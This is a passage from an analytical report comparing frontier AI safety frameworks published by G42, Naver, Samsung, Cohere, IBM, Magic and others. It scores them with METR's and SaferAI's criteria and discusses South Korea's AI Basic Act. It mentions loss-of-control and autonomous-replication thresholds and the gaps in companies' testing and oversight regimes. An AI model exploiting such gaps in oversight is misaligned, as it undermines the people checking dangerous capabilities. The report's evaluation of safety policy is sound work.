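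Because METR and SaferAI helped with the framework, it shows that G42 was willing to ask specialists and to publish a demanding text under its own name. It doesn't show that G42's staff understood how to test for severe risks, as it would have if they had written it alone. The willingness still matters, because a company that only wanted to say it had a framework could have published a much shorter document. But advisers who draft an audit clause can't make the company hire an auditor.

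Governance clauses are also the easiest part of a framework to bring in from outside. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees and audits for decades, so a consultant can describe them to a company with little experience of frontier AI. Nobody has an equally well-tested method for deciding how much help with a pathogen is too much for a model to give, and G42's framework is as vague on that question as most of the others.

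### Marking a text one helped to write

SaferAI discloses its role in G42's framework three times in its study, which informs readers of the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

The larger problem is that SaferAI presumably based its advice to G42 on the same ideas as its grading criteria. It took those criteria from a 2025 paper on risk management, three of whose authors also worked on the study. G42 should therefore score well even if the graders are fair. The results fit this, since G42 scores highest in governance and risk mitigation, the two areas it credits its advisers with shaping.

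A few of the marks also look generous. SaferAI gave G42 90 per cent for external audits and Anthropic only 75, because Anthropic's reviews check only whether staff have followed procedure. But G42's auditors are to "verify compliance with the Framework", which sounds much the same. SaferAI gave G42's internal audits only 25 per cent, objecting that verifying compliance differs from checking whether controls work. It also gave G42 credit under external audits for promising to seek expert advice on its assessments, though it notes elsewhere in the study that G42 will do so only "as deemed appropriate".

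The scores for anonymous reporting raise a similar question. G42 received 90 per cent and Microsoft 75, although Microsoft also promises protection from retaliation and the passages SaferAI quotes from G42 contain no such promise. SaferAI also lists among G42's strengths that it named the outside collaborators, presumably including SaferAI itself, who helped refine its list of risks.

None of this proves bias. There may be good reasons for each mark, and SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every one, so others can check it. It also criticised G42 for imprecise thresholds and for not committing to share its test results, and gave it only 24 per cent overall. A couple of generous marks among 65 criteria would barely change that total. But G42 leads Meta by only three points and Google DeepMind by four, so slightly generous marks across many criteria could explain why it ranks above them.

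SaferAI should have left G42 out of the ranking or asked another organisation to score it. SaferAI's quotations from the framework are useful evidence, but G42's third place is not. The placing is also hard to check, because METR also helped G42 and the Future of Life Institute's index does not cover the company.

### A leaderboard without a verdict

Along with the framework, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, which it describes as an open platform for measuring the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Few late adopters had anything similar when they published their frameworks. Inception's test suite must have existed by the launch, so G42 had done some practical work in addition to writing the framework.

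A leaderboard is not yet a reported test in the sense used for Amazon and Meta, because it compares models with one another, while a threshold requires a judgement about one model. A model could come last on the leaderboard and still be able to help a novice make a weapon, if all the others could too. G42 would also have to decide which score amounts to "enabling" someone with introductory biology. The framework gives no figure for this, and it has no threshold for chemistry.

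It is unclear whether any model G42 built or backed has appeared on the leaderboard. The company does not seem to have published whether any of its models is above or below either threshold. On the available evidence, G42 promised more than Amazon, with a more impressive framework on governance, but has done less to carry out its promises. Amazon reported tests of a named model within five months.

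### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), also in Abu Dhabi, signed the pledge on the same day as G42 and had the same nine months to write a framework. In December 2025, METR still listed it among the signatories that had not published one.

TII made the pledge but produced no document, while G42 made the pledge, worked with two expert advisers, and produced a detailed one. The advisers, METR and SaferAI, probably explain part of the difference. Without them, G42's framework would very likely have been vaguer, particularly on governance. It is less clear whether G42 would have published a framework at all without their help. The company wanted one for its own reasons, which may have led it both to seek help and to publish.

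TII could also have had help, since METR offers advice to any frontier lab and has published a template for companies behind the leaders. Under the template, a company runs simple benchmarks during development and before each deployment. As long as its best model scores below certain limits and was trained on no more biological data than a typical language model, the company carries on as before. If the model fails any of these checks, stricter measures take effect. METR sets the limits low because it acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

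A research institute that can train language models can also run benchmarks on them, so the difficulty of the work does not explain why TII published nothing. An open offer of help on a website may be too easy to ignore. G42 may have had an adviser who called, read drafts and set deadlines for the next one, which is harder to ignore. It would be useful to know whether METR or SaferAI ever approached TII. If they did and TII declined, expert help works only for companies that already want a framework. If nobody approached TII, a few phone calls before the deadline might have produced a thirteenth framework.

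## Naver and Samsung: the host country's signatories

South Korea helped broker the Seoul commitments, so its government had a more direct interest than most in its own companies keeping them. Two Korean companies signed, Naver and Samsung Electronics. Naver runs search, shopping and cloud services and builds the HyperCLOVA X language models. It published its framework before any other late adopter. Samsung published a document about AI on its devices, but METR does not count it as a framework. Neither company set a capability threshold.

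### Twenty-seven days

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) gives its first publication date as 17 June 2024, 27 days after the pledge. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, says Naver unveiled the framework at the summit, but Naver's press release also gives the June date. The copy now on Naver's website is a reissue, since it names as manager a safety centre that Naver founded only in March 2026. Its rules match those in a web version that Naver (2024) posted in August 2024.

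Naver may well have started work before the summit. Anthropic's first policy took months of senior staff time, and 27 days is very little for a large company to draft and approve a policy. Naver's press release presents the framework as the next step after its 2021 AI ethics principles and 2022 ethics review process, and does not mention Seoul. In a blog post, Naver (2024) also says it took part in the 2023 AI Safety Summit, where governments had already asked companies for such policies.

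On the other hand, the framework is short and its rules are simple, so a small team could have written it in four weeks. Most likely, Naver already had some of the material and the summit gave it a reason to publish. Its framework is therefore weaker evidence of the pledge's influence than those that other companies published just before the deadline.

### Loss of control: a schedule for evaluations

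Naver divides severe risks into loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", a concern taken directly from the AI safety field. Its inclusion is surprising because Naver is a search company with few visible ties to that field, and G42 and Meta both left loss of control out of their first frameworks.

To manage this risk, Naver sorts models into three levels. "Hyperscale" models need no regular evaluation. "Frontier" models, the most capable that exist or will arrive in the next few years, need one every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Naver lets training computation stand in for performance, so a successor trained with six times as much computation as the last model evaluated would need an evaluation immediately. Naver will decide later how to evaluate "future" models.

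It is unclear which level Naver's own model belonged to. In the framework, Naver describes itself as the third company to build a "hyperscale" model centred on its own language. In the blog post two months later, it called HyperCLOVA X both a hyperscale model and a frontier model. Frontier models must be evaluated four times a year, while hyperscale models are exempt.

The schedule also leaves out most of what a testing plan needs. Naver does not name the tests for loss of control, say how hard testers should try to elicit a model's abilities, or specify what result it would consider worrying. It also does not say what would follow from a bad result, because its release rules are written for misuse rather than loss of control.

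### Misuse: a matrix for release

For misuse, which includes the development of biochemical weapons, Naver bases its release decisions on whether a system is for general or special purposes and how much it needs safety guardrails.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
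| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

The matrix works best for specialised tools. Naver's example is a system for developing biochemical materials, which only people with particular qualifications could use.

The bottom-right cell looks stricter than the rules at Amazon or Microsoft, which allow a release once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. But Naver says only that systems in this cell may exist "in theory", and its press release describes a softer rule, under which Naver holds back all systems that need extensive safety measures, whatever their purpose, until it has reduced the risk.

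Naver uses "need for safety guardrails" instead of a capability threshold. Teams from across the company are supposed to identify the risks and calculate their probability, but Naver does not specify what level of capability, probability or harm makes the need high.

Suppose a new HyperCLOVA X model could talk a biology student through making a dangerous pathogen. It would probably cross the biological threshold in G42's framework. Naver's staff might judge the need for guardrails high and withhold the model until they had working safeguards. They might also judge the need low because other chatbots already gave similar help, and release the model with monitoring. Naver's matrix allows both decisions, so it does not meet the Seoul requirement that someone can assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

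METR finds five of its nine elements in Naver's framework, including a condition for halting deployment and a schedule for evaluations. The missing four are thresholds, a commitment to elicit full capabilities, a condition for halting development, and measures to protect model weights from theft. Naver is the only one of the twelve companies without such protections for model weights. Governance is a stronger part of its framework, since the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, whereas G42's governance board is a committee of employees.

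### What Naver tested

Naver was testing its models for ordinary harms before the summit. It had run a red team since 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. In April 2024 it held a public red-teaming contest in which participants tried to provoke harmful answers in seven areas. These included bias, disinformation, illegal content and cyberattacks, but not biological or chemical weapons.

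The datasets that Naver names in the framework have a similar focus. Naver built them for Korean language and society, and its press release describes one as a way to reduce bias on delicate subjects such as religion and ethics. The datasets are useful because a model can behave well in English and badly in Korean, but they do not measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

Naver included no test results in the framework and did not promise to publish any. Results from the quarterly evaluations would most naturally appear in its technical reports on HyperCLOVA X models. Bias scores, toxicity scores or a high refusal rate in such a report would not show that Naver had run its loss-of-control evaluations.

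The South Korean government could have supplied some of the missing evidence, but Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the country's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, none of them before release. The institute tests for offensive cyber abilities, but it has no legal or institutional channel for receiving models in advance. The science ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one.

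The ministry replied, fairly, that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models. As an example, it cited the published evaluation of Kanana, a model from Kakao. Kakao never signed the Seoul commitments, so the pledge had little to do with that evaluation.

### Samsung and the other Seoul pledge

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page description of how the company checks AI that runs on consumer devices. One part covers the quality and privacy of training data. The other covers safety evaluation and red-teaming, in four steps:

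1. Staff work out the threats to a model and plan the evaluation.
2. They choose benchmarks and reference models, and design attacks.
3. They run the tests, with red-teamers working in an isolated environment.
4. Developers fix the problems, for example by retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the evaluators test again.

This is a sensible process for a phone maker, but the benchmarks measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. Samsung doesn't mention biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. The company sets no threshold and describes no result that would stop a release.

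These omissions are presumably why METR leaves the document off its list of frameworks for severe risks. Samsung could fairly reply that a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to pose such risks, but it signed a pledge about frontier models and does not say in the document whether it has or plans to build any.

On its web page *AI Ethics*, last updated in June 2026, Samsung says that announcing the framework fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

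The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) is easy to confuse with the frontier commitments. Fourteen companies made the pledge on 22 May 2024, the summit's second day, and eight of them had also signed the frontier commitments. The pledge covers responsible development, innovation and fair access to AI's benefits. Companies promise to have internal policies for identifying risks, use the results of evaluations, and respond to safety incidents. They also promise to work on watermarking "where appropriate", help smaller firms and train workers. The text has no thresholds, no promise to halt work and no deadline for publishing a framework.

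By that standard, Samsung did what it promised. But only the frontier commitments called for a published safety framework by the Paris summit, which is when Samsung announced one. The timing suggests that Samsung was responding to the stricter pledge, at least in form, though it credits the looser one on its web page. It may have mixed up the two, or it may have preferred to mention the pledge that its document satisfied.

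The business pledge also shows the extent of the host government's influence. Six Korean companies signed it: Naver, Samsung, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. Only Naver and Samsung also signed the frontier commitments, so the other four did not promise to set thresholds.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea has since passed the AI Basic Act, which partly overlaps with the Seoul commitments and took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a limit set by decree. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout such a system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

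The ministry's draft decree set the limit at 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The government planned to finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. A developer would reach the limit by training a model with 500 billion active parameters on about 33 trillion tokens, which would take roughly fourteen times the computing that Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1.

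Computing is only one of the criteria. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the law took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met them all. Jie also reports a grace period of at least a year without investigations or penalties. After that, a company can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct a violation, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), a trivial sum for a company the size of Samsung or Naver.

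In August 2026 the ministry still had only a draft of the notice explaining how to comply with Article 32. BSA, a software industry group, asked the ministry in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) to postpone the notice until it had finished revising the Act.

So the law gave neither company much reason to write a threshold for severe risks. Samsung does not seem to have changed its framework in response, and five months after the Act took effect, the company's ethics page does not mention it. Naver, however, responded to a different part of the law.

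### Naver's second framework

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, dated 7 July 2026, gives three reasons for the revision: Naver is building AI into more of its services, those services increasingly combine several models, and laws such as the AI Basic Act have changed. Naver now calls the original framework a "Beta".

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | Mainly models | Services, which may combine Naver's models with other companies' |
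| Main risks | Loss of control; misuse, including biochemical weapons | Physical harm, economic harm and unjust discrimination |
| Special uses | For example, developing biochemical materials | Areas that the Act treats as high-impact |
| Timing | Every three months, or after a sixfold increase in performance | Before launch for the riskiest services, with further checks afterwards |
| Strictest outcome in the matrix | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating |

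The high-impact areas come from a separate part of the law. In the translation published with CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), they include health care, energy, transport, hiring and loans. Naver has moved its strictest category from tools that might help make a weapon to services such as these. A company with tens of millions of users is right to check for unfair loan decisions, which can do serious harm. But in January the government believed that no Korean service yet counted as high-impact, so few of Naver's services may qualify.

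The change makes some sense for Naver's business, because the same model can be harmless in a shopping assistant and dangerous in a medical one, and testing the model alone would miss the difference. But checks on a service can miss dangers in the model itself. A shopping assistant might pass every check even though its underlying model could explain how to make a nerve agent to anyone who got past the filters.

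Naver may still evaluate its models separately. Its new AI Safety Center oversees safety "from the model to the service", and the 2024 document remains on its website. But the new framework has no loss-of-control category and no three-month cycle, and it is unclear whether the old schedule still applies. Naver says it built the new list of risks on the misuse risks in the first framework. It explained the move from models to services, as the Seoul commitments require, but gave no reason for dropping the loss-of-control category.

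## Cohere, IBM and Magic: companies that place the danger out of reach

Naver and Samsung left out capability thresholds without saying why. Cohere left them out because it thought the evidence on severe risks was too immature to build thresholds on. IBM described the governance it already had. Magic set thresholds but put off writing the tests until its models became good enough at programming. Cohere, IBM and Magic did not commit to testing for dangerous capabilities straight away, and it is debatable whether documents like theirs show that testing has spread.

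### Cohere's case against thresholds

Cohere, a Canadian company, sells language models to businesses in sectors such as finance, manufacturing and health care. Some customers run the models on their own servers, where Cohere cannot see what they do. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) argues that a model's risk depends on who uses it and what data it can access. Cohere therefore focuses on harms its customers might face, and rates four as examples.

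| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for a hiring manager | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Prompting a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Prompting a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

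These are serious harms, and a bank that screens job applicants has good reason to worry about the first. Cohere's malware rating is less well supported. The company calls the likelihood low because employers usually control how staff use their systems. This reasoning depends on customers' rules, so the rating would be the same however good the model was at writing malware.

Cohere then explains why it leaves out risks that most other frameworks cover, including "radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy, and self-replication". It objects that studies of these dangers often lack clear threat models or developed methods. On biological weapons, it says researchers look at access to information but ignore the other steps an attacker must complete, and do not systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere (2025) said more bluntly that it was "not focused on speculative risks"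 in its announcement of 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit.

The objection about biology was partly fair at the time, since even Amazon's first published tests lacked a comparison group, but other developers were already working on the problem. METR notes that Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the same month as Cohere's framework, and tested how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen. OpenAI found that its deep research model, before safeguards, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Amazon later ran a large uplift study too. These studies don't settle how dangerous the models are, but they are the kind of research that Cohere said was missing.

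Even if the evidence was as poor as Cohere thought, its conclusion does not follow. Poor evidence is a reason to doubt that any particular threshold is in the right place, but not to think the danger is small. Normally it would be a reason to collect more evidence. Cohere instead limits its checks to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". This rule lets a company keep a risk off its list indefinitely by never measuring it.

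### No worse than the last model

Cohere considers a model safe to launch when its tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, a rule it calls its "bright line". The chief scientist makes the final decision on whether to launch. The tests include BOLD, a public benchmark for bias, and Cohere publishes its BOLD results. Outside specialists try to break into the software packages that contain the models. Cohere also runs red-teaming exercises, which may include outsiders such as the American standards agency NIST.

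For bias or security, this rule is a sensible minimum, and it is easier to apply than most companies' thresholds because it only requires comparing two sets of scores. It does not work for dangerous capabilities, where the risk comes from models getting better. Suppose each new Cohere model can solve a few more virology laboratory problems than the last, while refusing harmful requests just as often. Every model would pass, and after several releases Cohere could be selling one that can coach a novice through dangerous work, without the rule ever having required anyone to investigate. If Cohere did include a biology test, the rule would require an investigation only when a model did worse on it.

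Under the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, companies add safeguards as needed to keep risks "below the pre-defined thresholds". Cohere's baseline changes with every release, so it cannot serve as a pre-defined threshold.

METR credits Cohere with four of the nine elements it looks for in a framework, the fewest of the twelve companies. Any careful software company might have these four: protection for model weights, safeguards on deployment, accountability and a process for updates. Cohere lacks the elements that make up a plan for dangerous-capability tests, which are thresholds, conditions for halting development or deployment, a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities and a schedule for evaluations.

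This position looks deliberate, since it fits the priorities Cohere's chief executive set out when the company signed the pledge. Cohere also thanked the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing its text. Both are better known for work on civil liberties and technology's effects on society than for research on catastrophic risks. Amazon and G42, by contrast, thanked METR.

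### After the framework

By June 2026 Cohere was advertising Command A+ as its "fastest, most powerful language model yet" and offering it as open source, which normally means that anyone can download and run it. This weakens the reasoning behind Cohere's framework, which rated malware unlikely because employers supervise the staff who use its models. Someone who downloads a model at home has no such supervision. Cohere can cut off abusive accounts when it hosts a model, and it expects customers to monitor the copies they host themselves, but neither safeguard covers a member of the public running the model on their own computer.

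Cohere had acknowledged in 2025 that the same models would have "a different risk profile" in a consumer chatbot. An open release therefore calls for a new assessment by Cohere's own method. It is unclear whether Cohere made one. In December 2026 its website still described the framework as the first published version.

### IBM's existing governance

IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale*, its response to the Seoul commitments, on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The document's full title includes the words "AI Safety and Governance Framework", but METR does not count it as a safety framework.

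IBM claimed only that its governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives", not that it had done what the commitments required. Those objectives are to manage risk well, be accountable and be transparent, and almost any large company with a compliance department could say that it aligns with them. IBM avoided saying whether it had published a threshold for help with a biological weapon, a claim that outsiders could much more easily have shown to be false.

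IBM also described AI as a tool whose performance depends on how people develop, train, tune and use it. Few would disagree, but a company that thinks about AI mainly this way will tend to write controls for its staff and customers, and may never ask what an attacker could do with the most capable version of its model.

A later IBM account, from July 2026, has the same emphasis. IBM describes a Responsible Technology and Governance Framework that it carries out through an internal governance programme, training and tools. The tools include AI Fairness 360, which checks for bias, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which helps developers defend models against attacks. IBM has also built its Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks, into watsonx.governance, a product it sells to other companies.

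IBM therefore has people who understand AI risk well enough to sell software for managing it, so it could not easily cite a lack of staff, as a small start-up might. Like Inflection, it could argue that it has no frontier models, but that is a weak excuse for publishing no plan. It is unclear whether IBM has tested its recent models for dangerous capabilities.

### Magic's coding score

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024 covers four threats. METR quotes the level of ability at which Magic would need strong safeguards for each:

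- Cyberattacks: among other examples, the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. Another is that an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking such infrastructure.
- AI research: the model can replace high-level machine-learning researchers, or dramatically speeds up the growth of effective computing power for AI.
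- Autonomous replication: given its own weights and a prompt to do so, the model could pay for its own operation through cybercrime and make any number of copies of itself.
- Biological weapons: with the model's help, a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert could make a novel threat.

Magic calls these levels illustrative, but the figures in the first are more definite than Amazon's "material uplift". Magic had no way to test for the levels, however. It promised to develop detailed tests with experts before deploying frontier coding models, and used a coding benchmark to decide when that work had to start.

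The benchmark is LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The rule works as follows:

1. Magic's engineers score its models on LiveCodeBench and on private coding tests.
2. If a model exceeds 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, the engineers immediately tell the company's leadership and board.
3. Magic must then add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it does substantial further development or releases such a model to the public.
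4. If adequate tests are not ready when a model passes the score, Magic halts further development until they are.
5. If the tests show that a threat has passed a "red line", Magic adds safeguards. In the worst case it delays or pauses development until it has contained the danger.

Magic's trigger of 50 per cent was just above the level of a leading model of the time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, the template for companies behind the leaders, gives a score of 48.8 per cent for Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from April to June 2024. To succeed in selling an automated programmer, Magic would eventually have to pass 50 per cent, and the rule would then apply.

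Magic's benchmark measures coding ability, which is a reasonable warning sign for cyberattacks and automated AI research but a poor one for biological risks. This weakness matters less for Magic than it would for a company that works in biology, such as G42. According to METR, Magic makes no commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. A model that scores 45 per cent after training might pass 50 once someone gives it better prompts or tools, but the rule as quoted covers only the score at the end of the training run.

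Magic may also raise the score if public evidence emerges that models above the old level could spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. The board has to approve the change, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a fixed score would eventually force a company to run expensive tests on ordinary models. But other companies' releases could supply the evidence for relaxing the rule. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has the same weakness.

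It is unclear whether any Magic model has ever passed 50 per cent. The company promises its board a quarterly report on its models' scores, but outsiders do not see it. If a model passed, Magic would have to add tests to its policy, yet in December 2025 METR was still quoting the original text, which left the tests for later. It seems most likely that no model had passed, but Magic may have kept a revision private or failed to follow its rule. Coding models have also improved so much since 2024 that a company could now exceed 50 per cent while remaining well behind the leaders.

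### Does "not yet" count?

There is a good argument for counting a framework like Magic's. The company has committed in writing, in advance, to test its models once they reach a certain level of ability. Employees can point to the promise if managers later want to skip the tests. Such a framework also avoids a large uplift study of every small model, which would waste the time of scarce experts. METR itself designed a lighter procedure for companies behind the frontier, and Alaga and colleagues likewise see an advantage in frameworks that developers can fit to their own circumstances.

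On the other side, nobody has run a dangerous-capability test, so the belief that a model is too weak to need one is only a guess about its abilities.

Amazon's experience shows why guessing is not enough. A guess that its Nova models were below every threshold would have been correct, but Amazon would not have learned of the radiological uplift that led it to add filters. Radiological weapons are one of the subjects that Cohere set aside as immature.

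Being behind the frontier also becomes less reassuring as the frontier advances, because a company can build a far more capable model every year and remain just as far behind. If its model can help someone grow a pathogen, the fact that a rival's model is better at it doesn't make it any safer.

The objections seem decisive if the question is whether testing itself has spread, because a promise to test later is not a test. Such a promise can still be a testing plan if its condition could realistically come true and someone would notice when it did. Magic's document largely meets that description. Cohere names no condition, so its document doesn't qualify.

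### A trigger, a screening test and a review date

A "not yet" framework should count as a testing plan if it has three features. The first is an observable result, chosen in advance, that triggers full dangerous-capability tests. This could be a benchmark score, but not "when the science has matured", because the company can always say that the science has not matured enough.

The second is a quick screening test that the company already runs on its new models. Without one, nothing could activate the trigger. In its template, METR suggests public benchmarks and leaves each developer to fill in the limits. One is BioLP-Bench, a test of laboratory protocols that Amazon also used. METR lists scores of 38.4 per cent for the average expert, 33 for OpenAI's o1 and 20 for its older GPT-4o. A developer with a much weaker model could set its limit below all three and do no testing beyond this screening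 until a model exceeded it.

G42 has a different shortcut. It first runs open-source and in-house benchmarks for the hazardous capability. If its model does worse on the open-source ones than an outside model that has definitely tested below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too, according to its framework as quoted by METR. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it works only if another company has tested its model well and published enough for G42 to rely on.

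The third feature is a deadline for reviewing the trigger and the screening test, because benchmarks become too easy and companies' plans change. In METR's template, the developer discusses its scores with an outside auditor every three to six months and publishes them with each model release, so that readers can see how close the trigger is.

The table applies these tests to the three companies, for severe risks only.

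| | Trigger | Screening test | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Over 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench | The same benchmark, at the end of a training run | Quarterly report to the board, but no public review |
| Cohere | None | None; it tests for bias, security and other harms | None; it will update the framework as practices develop |
| IBM | None published | None published | None published |

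Magic meets the first two criteria and partly meets the third. Its policy would be much more useful if the company published its LiveCodeBench scores, because anyone could then tell whether the rule had come into force. Of the three companies, only Magic has published a testing plan for severe risks, which it wrote before joining the pledge. Cohere has published a framework without such a plan, and IBM has published neither.

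A company could game this criterion by choosing a trigger that its models will never reach, or a benchmark on which they do unusually badly. The criterion does not prevent that, but it ensures that the company publishes a number, which others can compare with rival models and criticise if it looks too high.

Cohere could meet all three conditions without changing its mind, though they might also seem unfair to a company that has thought about the question and disagrees with the safety-adjacent labs. It could run a public biology benchmark on Command A+ and each later model, name the score at which it would bring in outside experts, and reconsider that score every February. If Cohere is right that the danger is speculative, the results would be its best evidence.

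## How the late adopters' frameworks compare with those of the safety-adjacent labs

Most late adopters' frameworks cover the same topics as those of the three safety-adjacent labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), but in vaguer terms. The two groups differ more in testing. All three labs publish dangerous-capability tests of their main models. Of the nine late adopters, only Amazon and Meta have published such tests and compared the results with their own thresholds.

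### Which elements each framework has

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements in December 2025. The table adds up its findings for each company.

| Company | Elements | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 9 | Nothing |
| Meta, G42, Microsoft | 9 | Nothing |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment, full elicitation |
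| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development, full elicitation, evaluation schedule |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, full elicitation |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, full elicitation, evaluation schedule |
| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, conditions for halting development or deployment, full elicitation, evaluation schedule |

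The late adopters' frameworks include an average of 6.9 of the nine elements. They most often lack a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities, which five of them leave out. This element also depends most on experience of dangerous-capability testing. All twelve companies have deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates.

The count favours the three labs because METR drew up its list in August 2024 from the policies it was then studying. These were presumably the three labs' own, since METR refers at one point to "all three policies". The labs were therefore almost certain to score nine out of nine. A late adopter that also scores nine has covered the topics that the labs covered in 2024.

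### How SaferAI scored the texts

SaferAI's study measures how firm and detailed the promises are, so a company scores higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider". Its 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. A researcher gave each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

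One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it would accept. Meta scored 75 per cent for its list of catastrophic outcomes. xAI scored 50 per cent because it quantified the harm from misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

SaferAI read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers, so Amazon gets no credit for its two test reports. The scores below come from a revision of the study that mentions Anthropic's February 2026 policy but still scores the May 2025 one. The two averages are simple means of SaferAI's figures, and all numbers are percentages.

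| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
| **Average of the three labs** | **29** | **32** | **35** | **23** | **27** |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 |
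| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| **Average of the nine late adopters** | **16** | **19** | **16** | **15** | **13** |

The late adopters' frameworks contain about three-quarters of METR's nine elements but score only a little over half the safety-adjacent labs' average here. The difference is clearest with Microsoft, whose framework contains all nine elements, as Anthropic's does, but scores about half as high.

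The gap is widest in treating risks, which covers security, safeguards and checks that they work. It is narrowest in analysing risks, which includes thresholds, because the safety-adjacent labs do poorly there too. Eight of the twelve frameworks score 10 per cent or less for quantitative thresholds. None scores more than 10 per cent for numerical safeguard standards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. Meta's April 2026 framework has since gone further than any in the study by giving example refusal rates.

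All these scores are low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent. Anthropic has the highest score, but it is twenty points below that, a larger gap than the one between the safety-adjacent labs and the late adopters.

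### Google DeepMind's place among the late adopters

The labs differ in ways the averages don't show. Judged only by their texts, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks score at least nine points higher than those of the other ten companies, while Google DeepMind's scores below both G42's and Meta's.

SaferAI attributes Google DeepMind's low score to discretionary wording, such as mitigations that "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind's governance score is lower than every late adopter's except Magic's and Cohere's. But it was the only company to cover all four risk areas SaferAI looked for: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research.

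Other raters put Google DeepMind well above Meta. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies' safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI explains that these raters also count research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better. So the rankings disagree partly because they measure different things, and a ranking of documents is not a reliable guide to which company is safer.

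The gap between the late adopters and the safety-adjacent labs is much more reliable than most of the individual placings. The one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, means very little. If all 65 criteria had the same weight, Google DeepMind could close it by moving from 25 to 50 per cent on three of them. The late adopters would need about 34 such improvements each to match the labs' average. Leaving out G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, lowers the late adopters' average by only a point.

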